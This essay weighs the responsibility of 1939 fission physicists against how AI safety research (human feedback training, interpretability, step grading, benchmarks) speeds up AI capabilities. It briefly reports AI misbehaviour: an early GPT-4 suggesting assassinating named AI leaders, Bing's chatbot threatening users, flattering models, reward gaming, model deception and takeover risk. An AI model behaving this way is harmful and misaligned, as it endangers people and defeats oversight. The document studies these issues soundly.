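Badash and colleagues looked for moral objections raised in 1939 to fission research and found hardly any. At a meeting of the American Physical Society that April, physicists argued about whether an experiment could blow up miles of landscape. There is no record of anyone there raising a moral doubt about a weapon that powerful.

The refusals came later, mostly from 1942 onwards. Joseph Platt, a physicist at the University of Rochester, turned down jobs on the bomb and worked on radar. He felt it was a "perversion" to make a huge bomb the first practical use of a great intellectual achievement. Volney Wilson at the University of Chicago did some calculations on chain reactions and then asked to stop. He changed his mind after Pearl Harbor and eventually went to Los Alamos.

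Badash and colleagues give several reasons for the silence. Most physicists thought a bomb was too remote to worry about, and those who took it seriously feared that Hitler would get it first. They had learned not to speculate beyond their data, and their professional societies did not take positions on public questions. They also found the physics fascinating. Above all, there was no precedent for holding anyone responsible for what others did with basic research. People in 1939 would have said that a scientist's social responsibility began where basic research turned into applied research, but Forge thinks this distinction doesn't settle who is responsible.

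Badash and colleagues conclude from this that a physicist could have been unaware that any moral question existed. Their own evidence makes this hard to believe of every physicist. Newspapers wrote about uranium bombs all year, and the Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard called fission a "diabolical discovery". But it had not occurred to most physicists that they might have to answer for publishing a measurement. That is a real excuse for someone who had never heard the idea, but it doesn't cover Joliot, because he had received Szilard's letter.

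### "Someone else would have found it"

C. P. Snow, the British scientist and novelist who edited the magazine *Discovery*, wrote on the eve of the war that people could not be trusted with a weapon of such power. He still thought that someone must build it if it was physically possible. "There is no ethical problem", he wrote, because there was no secret and every large laboratory would get the same results. As a defence of an individual scientist, the argument runs:

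1. If I don't do this work, someone else soon will.
2. The weapon will therefore arrive at about the same time either way.
3. People do not answer for harm that would have happened without them.

The first two steps are often true, since researchers often make the same discovery independently, but the third is false. A getaway driver can't escape conviction by proving that the gang had another driver waiting. If that defence worked, the other driver could have used it too, and nobody would answer for driving the car. The groups in Paris and at Columbia could each have pointed to the other in the same way.

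Scientists don't apply the third step to their successes either. Bridgstock and colleagues note that scientists like to claim credit when their work helps people. In 1939, physicists competed for credit over leads of a few days, even though someone else would soon have made the same discoveries.

A scientist makes less difference if others would do the same work anyway, and this matters to anyone deciding what to do. Forge mentions that most consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, see little point in discussing responsibility unless it bears on the future. Suppose Frisch had wondered in January 1939 whether to look for the pulses from splitting uranium. Skipping the experiment would have delayed the result by twelve days at most, and telling him that he would share responsibility for a bomb would not have shown him a way to prevent one.

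This is a good objection to using responsibility as the only guide, but scientists can easily apply it too quickly. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 90% chance that another laboratory will publish the same result within a month, and a 10% chance that it will take two years. Treating the first case as a full month, the expected delay from keeping quiet is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.3 months.

Someone else will probably find it soon here, but almost three-quarters of the expected delay comes from the chance that no one will. It also matters who finds it, and Snow must have thought so too, since he wanted America to get the bomb before Germany.

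The excuse that someone else would have done the same also fails for Joliot's refusal to keep quiet, though it holds for his discovery. Szilard's plan for secrecy collapsed largely because the Paris team refused to join it. The plan might have achieved little, but Joliot could not say that someone else would have refused if he had agreed.

### The people who chose later

Ernest Rutherford gave a different defence in a 1936 lecture. When people use science for ignoble ends, he said, it is "not the fault of the scientific man" but of the community that fails to control it.

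The history of the bomb supports this argument more than Rutherford could have known. Between Joliot's papers and Hiroshima, officials and officers funded a project, built factories, chose targets and dropped the bomb. They knew far more than Joliot had in 1939, and at each stage they could have decided otherwise. His neutron counts gave nobody a reason to destroy a city. If informed people freely choose to do harm, they are responsible for it, and that responsibility does not extend to everyone whose facts they used. Scientists who suppress results because they distrust governments also make a decision for the public that nobody elected them to make.

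This argument clears Hahn of blame for the bombing and largely clears Joliot. But it depends on blame being a fixed amount, so that whatever the last person takes is no longer anyone else's. If a shopkeeper sells petrol to a customer who has just threatened to burn down a neighbour's house, and the customer then does so, the customer has chosen freely and carries most of the blame, but the shopkeeper still has to answer for the sale. Williams-Jones similarly argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that researchers, funders and governments share responsibility for research today, and that sharing it does not diminish it. He asks who is in a position to notice a risk and what they can do about it.

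Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, also rejects the view that only engineers and politicians are to blame. He concedes that this defence of scientists is strongest for subjects with large peaceful uses, such as fission. It is much weaker for someone who discovers how to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb, because that discovery has almost no harmless use.

But foreseeable misuse alone can't make a researcher responsible, because someone will misuse almost any useful knowledge, including how to make steel. Uchii's *The Responsibility of the Scientist* discusses the writer Karaki's accusation that even physicists with no direct connection to the Manhattan Project should feel guilty about the bomb. A charge that broad applies equally to Joliot and to a colleague who spent the 1930s studying magnets. The objection is useful only if it requires that the misuse was specific and reasonably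 likely, and that the work brought it noticeably closer.

By that standard, the case against Joliot's April paper is fairly weak. Szilard had described the misuse specifically, but most physicists thought it unlikely, and the paper did more to draw governments' attention to uranium than to help anyone design a weapon. After 1945, Joliot could no longer call a bomb a remote possibility. He built France's first reactor soon after the war, when physicists already knew that reactors make plutonium. Physics Today recounts that he also became a leader of the movement to abolish nuclear weapons. He was trying to influence the later choice that Rutherford had left to the community. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, two years after Joliot died.

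## How AI safety research adds to AI capabilities

When Joliot published his neutron counts, he expected them to lead to power stations, and a bomb was a separate device that others still had to design. But AI safety researchers usually work on the same systems they worry about. If they get a model to follow instructions more reliably, or find out how it reaches its answers, their work may make it both safer and more useful. How much this adds to capabilities varies a lot between techniques, and the best-documented case is training on human feedback.

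### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how clean a table is, and a program that maximises a rough formula may score well without cleaning anything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues connected this difficulty with the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values.

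Their method replaces the formula with human judgement. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program trains on its predictions. If the reward model gives clips A and B total rewards of R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that the person picks A is

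P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 73%. If the person picks B instead, training raises B's reward relative to A's.

The method was practical because it needed little human time. A program may need thousands of hours of practice, but people had to judge less than 1% of it. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

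Christiano and colleagues hoped both to address the safety worry and to extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks, so the capabilities benefit was no surprise. The idea was not new. They cited work on learning from human ratings going back to 2011, including papers that applied the same basic approach to much simpler problems. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks.

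The method became commercially important when OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web text, not to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, and then to rank the answers it produced. They trained a reward model on the rankings, used reinforcement learning to tune GPT-3 to score well with it, and called the result InstructGPT.

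The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, it made things up about half as often, in 21% of answers compared with 41%. Compared with the computing that went into GPT-3, the final training runs cost

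(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They also argued that the work helps safety, because several proposals for controlling AI systems more capable than people build on human feedback, and testing it on real products shows where it fails.

The 85% preference for InstructGPT does not clearly show that it was more capable than GPT-3. When the team gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, InstructGPT's share of the preferences fell to 71%, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability. The new training also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. Human feedback seems mainly to have made existing abilities easier to use.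 That can matter as much commercially as new abilities, since few customers know how to get good answers from a difficult model.

Training a model with human feedback makes it safer only if the people giving feedback reward safe behaviour. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when they were harmful. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse any requests. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI then used more human feedback to make the model less harmful.

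### What ChatGPT owed to human feedback

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as "a sibling model to InstructGPT" and let anyone use it for free. Two months later, an estimated 100 million people were using it. Guest and colleagues cite a report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, declared a "code red" and devoted much more of its effort to AI products. People who feared a race to build powerful AI asked whether safety researchers had helped start one.

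Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, defended the research in 2023. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply from Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, quotes some of his arguments. He thought developers could have got almost the same results by training models to imitate good answers. He also thought that as the method became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would adopt it. He expected the side effects of safety research to account for only a small part of progress in AI.

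A comparison of two OpenAI models provides some evidence on the first argument. In the week of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI also released text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating human-written answers and highly scored answers from other models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), the newer model reportedly handled more complex instructions and wrote better long texts. But the older model had also benefited from scoring, so the comparison can't show how a model trained only on human-written examples would perform.

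In a cleaner comparison, people preferred the full version of InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a version trained only to imitate written answers. The reinforcement learning added in the full version therefore made a noticeable difference, but we can't tell from a preference of this size whether the public would have ignored a chatbot trained only by imitation.

People on Christiano's side think ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to talk to. Developers could already use OpenAI's instruction-following models through a programming interface, but those models had not attracted a similar rush of users. Critics answer that a company can offer a chatbot to everyone only if it behaves acceptably. They point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023, and guess that Microsoft built it without reinforcement learning from human feedback.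 Even if it did, badly chosen training examples could explain the chatbot's behaviour equally well.

Conjecture concedes that someone else might eventually have developed this particular method but objects to assuming so in general. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so good ideas could go unused. The history of fission supports this, since physicists had everything they needed to discover it more than four years before they did. For human feedback, though, the basic idea had been published by 2011, and large companies had an obvious reason to want models that follow instructions. It seems very likely that another group would have applied it to language models, but much less certain that this would have happened by 2022.

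The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues more broadly that alignment research in practice solves the problem of "building a product that people will pay for". That description fits InstructGPT well, since it had paying customers. The work could still have been useful for safety, because a method can help sell a product and also reveal how attempts to control a model go wrong.

### Interpretability and the design of models

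Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model. One of their goals is to detect a model that deceives its users, which may be impossible from its answers alone. But someone who understands how a model works may also see how to build a better one.

The clearest example is Hyena, a language model design that Michael Poli and colleagues published in 2023. Most language models are transformers, which compare every word in a text with every other word. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 32 times as long needs 1,024 times as many. Hyena avoids this growth. Guest and colleagues report that Poli's team said their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability.

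The team compared possible designs on small puzzles related to interpretability research. In one kind, a model reads pairs such as "a 4, b 7, c 2" and must answer 7 when it sees b again. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had found parts of transformers that do a similar look-up, and argued that these parts help a model learn from its prompt. A design that fails the puzzle will probably make a poor language model, so a researcher can reject it without paying for a large training run.

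The team's statement is good evidence that interpretability influenced Hyena, but not that the field needed interpretability to develop such a design. Researchers at DeepMind had tested neural networks' memory with a similar puzzle in 2014. Guest and colleagues also doubt that such insights add much overall, since so many people are already trying to build more capable systems. A more efficient design affects the most capable models only if their developers adopt it.

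Some critics in the AI safety community compare interpretability research to the American Moon programme. The space race took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. A rocket that can land at a chosen place on the Moon needs much the same technology as one that can hit a Soviet city, but the engineers could think of themselves as explorers. The critics argue that interpretability researchers similarly believe they are doing pure safety work while they build tools that companies will use to find and fix inefficiencies in their models.

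The analogy explains why people don't notice a military or commercial use of their work better than it shows how much their work contributes to that use. The missile programmes came first, and the space programme drew on their rockets. Within the space programme, armies found satellites very useful, but not space suits. Interpretability research is just as mixed. A tool that detects lying and a tool that finds unused parts of a network may use similar mathematics, but a company would get different things from them. The critics usefully suggest that researchers ask themselves who is likely to cite their work.

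Researchers have since used interpretability during training. In 2025 a group working with Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as flattery and making things up. They then trained models on flawed data while adding the pattern for the unwanted trait to the models' activity. Because the pattern was already present, training instilled less of the trait, and the models showed less of it afterwards, with little loss on a test of general knowledge. The research was aimed at safety, but customers also want models that make fewer things up.

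### Grading the steps of an argument

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. Researchers at Google popularised this in 2022, mainly to get better answers. Safety researchers also cared about the steps, because a model rewarded only for its final result may learn to reach it by methods nobody would approve of.

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, and adds them to get 408. The answer is correct, but only because the errors in the two steps cancel (the products should be 340 and 68). A grader who sees only the answer gives full marks and misses the two mistakes that checking each step would reveal.

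In 2023 a team at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers only, then used each to choose the best of many attempted solutions. The grader trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, and the other for 72%. OpenAI presented grading individual steps as good for both safety and performance.

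This work belongs to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers increasingly used the term for feedback on reasoning steps and for improving performance in mathematics, and that the field had largely turned into ordinary capabilities research.

Reasoning models work through long chains of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, but has not disclosed in its public documents whether grading these steps played a part in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its model R1 in January 2025. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards for correct final answers and for putting them in the right format. DeepSeek had also tried grading the steps, but found the benefits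 limited compared with the extra computing required.

DeepSeek built a strong reasoning model without the safety researchers' method of grading each step, which is fairly good evidence that the method was not essential. However, DeepSeek already knew from o1 that long chains of reasoning worked. The earlier work on human feedback may have contributed more to reasoning models. It gave AI companies people and software for applying reinforcement learning to language models, and the companies could then use both on new problems, as happened with Lawrence's staff and magnet.

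### Tests that become targets

Researchers need tests, called benchmarks, to find out whether a model is dangerous. But a benchmark also lets developers compare their models with those of other developers, and Ren and colleagues describe it as an "implicit competition". A developer with a good benchmark can see which changes to training help. If a computer can check the answers, the developer can also write thousands of similar problems and train the model on them.

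Researchers created GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to study how people could get reliable answers from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. They therefore made the questions too hard to answer with a web search. Developers soon adopted GPQA as a standard test of their models' scientific knowledge.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human programmers had checked. The test was part of OpenAI's programme for tracking severe risks, including models that can act with little supervision. Within months, developers were reporting their models' scores on it in product announcements.

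OpenAI's safety work probably did not create this competition. Academics had published the original, larger set of problems in 2023, and companies wanted models that could write software anyway. The checked version mostly gave them a more accurate score. A test is most likely to change what developers do if it measures an ability they could sell but had no good way to measure. The abilities to write software and to work unsupervised are both valuable and potentially dangerous, so tests of them carry more of this risk than tests of knowledge about pathogens, where a high score does little to help sell a model.

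### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If more capable models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a company can train a larger model and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, call this "safetywashing". In 2024 they measured how closely scores on a range of safety benchmarks tracked general capability.

To measure capability with a single number, the researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

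The measure, Spearman's correlation, is easy to calculate for a small case. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. For n models without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

A result of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

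| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
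| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first five benchmarks in the table track general capability at least as well as a typical capability test does. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The negative correlations show problems that were worse in more capable models, which tended to flatter users more and had more knowledge about weapons.

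The results in the middle are less certain. With 26 independent models, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 39% in either direction (1.96 / √25), so the true correlations for Discrim-Eval and GCG could easily be zero. Several models also came from the same families, so they were not fully independent, which adds to the uncertainty.

How researchers score a test can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, while another is 90% confident and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score, in which lower is better, adds the calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy:

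0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model, and 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second.

The second looks much better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. For the language models in the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had cited results from part of a bias test as evidence of safety, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Researchers also have reasons to mislabel work as safety research, since the label can attract grants, and people tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research.

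None of these correlations shows that safety research made models more capable. The study compared finished models, and models trained with more computing power score higher on both medical questions and TruthfulQA. The two scores would therefore rise together even if truthfulness research had never improved a model.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a safety project won't add to them, either. More capable models were no better at resisting attacks on their safeguards, but a defence that worked might persuade a bank to buy a model it would otherwise have turned down.

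To measure what a technique adds, researchers have to apply it to one copy of a model and compare the result with an otherwise identical copy. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" made this comparison for InstructGPT and found that contractors strongly preferred the new model's answers, while some test scores fell. Comparing models from different companies could not have isolated these effects, because the models would also have differed in other ways.

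### Safety as permission

Safety research can also speed up AI without improving any model's abilities, because developers release a system sooner if they think it is safe enough. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to benefit.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $50 million and bring society as a whole $200 million, while a disaster would cost the developer $500 million and society $10 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 50/500 = 10%, but society gains only if it is below 200/10,000 = 2%.

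| Chance of disaster | Does the developer release it? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | 200 − 500 = −$300 million |
| 1% | Yes | 200 − 100 = +$100 million |

In this example, safety research makes society worse off if it lowers the risk from 15% to 5%, but better off if it lowers the risk to 1%. If the developer would have released the system at 15% anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to release one, the expected result without the research would have been 200 − 1,500 = −$1,300 million, and lowering the risk to 5% would improve it by $1 billion. The argument against safety research therefore depends on whether the risk was actually stopping the developer from releasing the system.

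Safety problems have sometimes kept AI systems out of use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 because users got it to post offensive messages. In 2026, doubts about reliability and security were among the main obstacles for organisations that wanted to use AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Progress on either would remove a reason to wait. Interpretability could have a similar effect where the law requires companies to explain automated decisions.

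Companies still decide whether to release a safer system. In 2022 Anthropic had a conversational model similar to ChatGPT and used it for research without offering it to the public. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT for free. Safety researchers had made that choice more attractive, but executives could have decided otherwise, as officials could have at each stage after Joliot's papers.

Revenue from a product can fund the next, more capable model. In an example from Guest and colleagues, human feedback made GPT-4 more useful and users more willing to pay for it. Useful models also help their developers write software and prepare training data.

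Warnings about AI can also speed up its development, because people who hear that a technology could be extremely dangerous learn that it could be extremely powerful. The Paris estimate of April 1939 had this effect on governments. Guest and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all went on to build some of the most capable models. They expected further discussion of AI's risks to add little, because by 2023 its power was already getting so much public attention.

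## Estimating the capabilities externality of a safety project

Safety researchers have to choose projects before anyone can measure what those projects add to capabilities. OpenAI, for example, learned how much people preferred InstructGPT only after building it. The history of fission shows which facts affected what research contributed to weapons. A researcher can look for the same facts about an AI project, although the history can't supply numbers for an estimate made in advance.

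### Five questions to ask in advance

A safety project might contribute to capabilities through a published technique, an engineer it trained, or a benchmark that developers train towards. It might also remove a reason to delay a release, or draw attention to an ability that nobody had thought valuable. Each route needs its own estimate, since a team that keeps its code private may still train people who later move to capabilities work.

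The estimate also depends on who else would find the result, and when. Frisch was twelve days ahead of Columbia, but fission had gone unnoticed for more than four years. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) says safety researchers often assume that capability researchers have already thought about the subject more deeply, so nothing an outsider writes will be new to them or speed them up. Cameron D. thinks this is wrong, partly because some questions have so many plausible lines of attack and links to other subjects that experts can work on them for years and miss a useful approach. Ida Noddack, for example, was right about uranium even though Fermi's group knew far more about neutron experiments.

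Something similar seems to have happened with language models. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text game run by a language model, reportedly knew that models do better when they write out their steps, a few years before this became common knowledge. Companies then began training models to do it. People disagree about how much the delay slowed progress, but it shows that companies can miss a useful technique even when they have strong reasons to want it.

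The third question is whether the work speeds up a bottleneck, since the formula for time gained subtracts any slack in the step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the group's model turns this into a median delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Three days is about 7% of six weeks, so over nine-tenths of the delay disappears because other research continues in the meantime. If the model is right, a safety technique that shortened one pretraining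 run by six weeks would probably also bring dangerous capabilities forward by only a few days.

It also matters who receives the result. Breit's committee let a few American researchers read the fission papers it withheld from everyone else. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) similarly released the main set of test data from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* to people who request it through a form. But they developed the tests with Anthropic, so one of the companies best able to train on such data was involved from the start.

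The last step is to weigh the time lost against the safety gained:

net benefit = S − h × d.

Here S is how much the project's safety results lower the chance of a disaster, d is how many days sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because of the project, and h is how much each of those days raises the chance of a disaster.

S can include more than better training methods. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes progress in making AI safe from the ability to evaluate risks and the ability to hold back development when necessary. A test that makes no model safer could still give a government good evidence for stopping a dangerous one. In that case d could even be negative, because the project would have delayed development.

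### Rules that replace the arithmetic

Few researchers make a calculation like this, and many follow a simpler rule. The strictest one in common use tells safety researchers to avoid measurably improving general capabilities, which its defenders define as abilities that help with almost everything, such as prediction, planning and efficient learning. The rule allows work on making image classifiers harder to fool because this has tended to lower their accuracy on ordinary images. If such work ever became the best way to raise accuracy, capability researchers would take it up, and under the rule safety researchers should then move to something else.

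The rule can help divide a vague goal into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, where honesty means that a model reports what it internally represents as true. A more accurate model is more capable, so under the rule safety researchers would work on calibration and honesty.

Defenders of this rule accept that the balance between safety and acceleration ultimately matters. But they worry that researchers with a favourite idea and a rival to beat will nearly always conclude that the balance favours their own project, so following a fixed rule may work better than judging each case. Conjecture is similarly strict. It concedes that circumstances might require someone to speed up AI, but wants much stronger evidence of this than people usually ask for.

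The rule leaves out commercial value. Companies held back some products because language models confidently said false things, so research on honesty could bring in money even if it didn't make any model more capable. Defenders reply that this effect is small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.

A bigger problem is that the rule can exclude the most useful project. Suppose one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and another, for the same labour, yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. If it takes x units of safety to make up for one unit of capabilities, the second project is better when

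10 − x > 1, or x < 9.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that a technique can be both safety work and capabilities work. Training on human feedback is both, and the essay argues that it accelerated capabilities too much for the alignment it achieved. It helped a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a product, but much less with the kind needed to stop a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) from killing everyone.

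The essay also predicts that people who join an AI company to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. People who have many ideas and drop them easily should do better than people devoted to one big idea. That seems plausible, and it's useful to anyone deciding whom to send.

But a ratio doesn't show how large a project's effects are. In the example above, the project that doesn't advance capabilities has an infinitely good ratio but achieves a tenth as much safety as the other project. Ratios would be the right guide if the world could tolerate only a fixed amount of acceleration and had to choose the projects that produced the most safety within that limit. An individual researcher is usually limited instead by their own working years.

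Some researchers think calendar time is scarcer still, and a toy model explains why. Suppose that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large numbers of people can do 900 of them at the same time, in chunks of five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, the slack is

26 − 25 = 1 year.

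A project that completed all 900 parallel person-years but made powerful AI arrive two years sooner would leave the four long problems unfinished. On this view, observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, which many people can share, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may have to happen in sequence. Researchers should not give up calendar time to get more parallel work done.

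The model is useful because it shows that safety gained and time lost may not be interchangeable. However, its dramatic result depends on knowing the dates exactly. With a year of slack, losing eleven days costs nothing at all. Suppose instead that nobody knows whether the long problems will be finished early or late, and that every outcome from five years early to five years late is equally likely. Losing eleven days then turns success into failure in

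11 / 3,650 ≈ 0.3% of cases.

Timelines to powerful AI have also become much shorter. If it is only a few years away, a problem that takes 25 years to solve will not be solved in time, so protecting time for it achieves nothing. The argument still applies to sequential work that takes two or three years, such as negotiating a treaty or developing ways to verify how other countries use their chips.

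The most permissive rule is to ignore small effects on general capabilities because companies already work on those capabilities as hard as they can. Whether this is reasonable depends on how small the effects are.

### How many days does safety research cost?

According to a rough estimate from an online debate after ChatGPT's release, safety researchers would speed up AI progress by less than 1% if they made up a tenth of all researchers and didn't worry about side effects. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because they would duplicate one another's work and computing power also limits progress. Safety researchers should add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

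Suppose dangerous capabilities are three years, or 1,095 days, away. If progress is 1% faster, they arrive after

1,095 / 1.01 ≈ 1,084 days,

so the loss is just under 11 days.

Suppose an extra year to prepare would lower the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. Losing one day would then raise it by 10 / 365 ≈ 0.027 points, and losing the 11 days would raise it by about 0.3. All the safety research done in those three years would still be worth doing even if together it lowered the chance by only 1 point. The table changes one assumption at a time.

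| Assumptions | Days lost | Cost (percentage points) | Worth it for a gain of 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% faster, 3 years left, extra year worth 10 points | 11 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 3% faster | 32 | 0.9 | Barely |
| 10% faster | 100 | 2.7 | No |
| Extra year worth 40 points | 11 | 1.2 | No |
| 1 year left | 4 | 0.1 | Yes |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the harm from the speed-up outweighs the safety benefit once the speed-up exceeds about 3.4%. Safety researchers would then be speeding up AI slightly more than an equal number of extra capability researchers would, which is hard to believe of the field as a whole. If their work lowered the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, the speed-up would have to reach 50% to cancel the benefit.

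The value of an extra year is harder to judge. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) quote Amodei as saying that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, a few extra days may be worth little on their own, but a year could still help if governments used it to negotiate a longer slowdown.

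The row with one year left makes short timelines look reassuring partly because the table gives every day the same value. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. People with so little time left would presumably value each day more. If a day's value depends on its share of the remaining time, a 1% speed-up removes about 1% of the total value, whatever the deadline.

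Counting researchers may also overstate safety's share of research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might report how it uses computing power, with 64% going to capabilities research and 4% to other research. Safety could then have at most 4 / 68 ≈ 6% of the research computing, compared with the tenth of researchers in the estimate. Scaling the loss in proportion reduces it from 11 days to about 6.

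Larsen and Dean want companies to move computing power away from capabilities research, partly towards safety. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. If some of the freed chips went to safety research, the shift could gain far more time than that research's side effects on capabilities would lose. This works only if the company does less capabilities research, rather than buying more chips to keep it going at the same rate.

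The main weakness of the 1% estimate is that it is an average. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of producing a discovery that brings dangerous capabilities forward by six months, and otherwise has no effect on them. The expected loss is

0.02 × 183 ≈ 3.7 days,

a third of what the whole field is supposed to cost in three years. On the original assumptions, this costs 0.1 points. If the project's safety results are worth 0.05 points, it should not go ahead, even though safety research as a whole passes easily.

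The 1% estimate came with advice to look at the facts of each case. Its author also thought that safety-minded people had accelerated AI mainly on purpose, especially by helping OpenAI train GPT-3, which they expected to be a big advance in capabilities. If so, an estimate of side effects omits their most important contribution to capabilities.

### Making AI better at safety research

In 2026, safety researchers argued about whether to deliberately speed up some AI capabilities more than others, choosing those that would help AI do safety research. Cooper and colleagues explain that some people want this because AI may soon do most of the work of reducing AI risk, so a great deal depends on whether it becomes good at that work before it becomes dangerous. Models are worse at problems whose answers nobody can check by experiment or proof, including many safety questions. Cooper and colleagues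 call the skill these problems require "conceptual reasoning".

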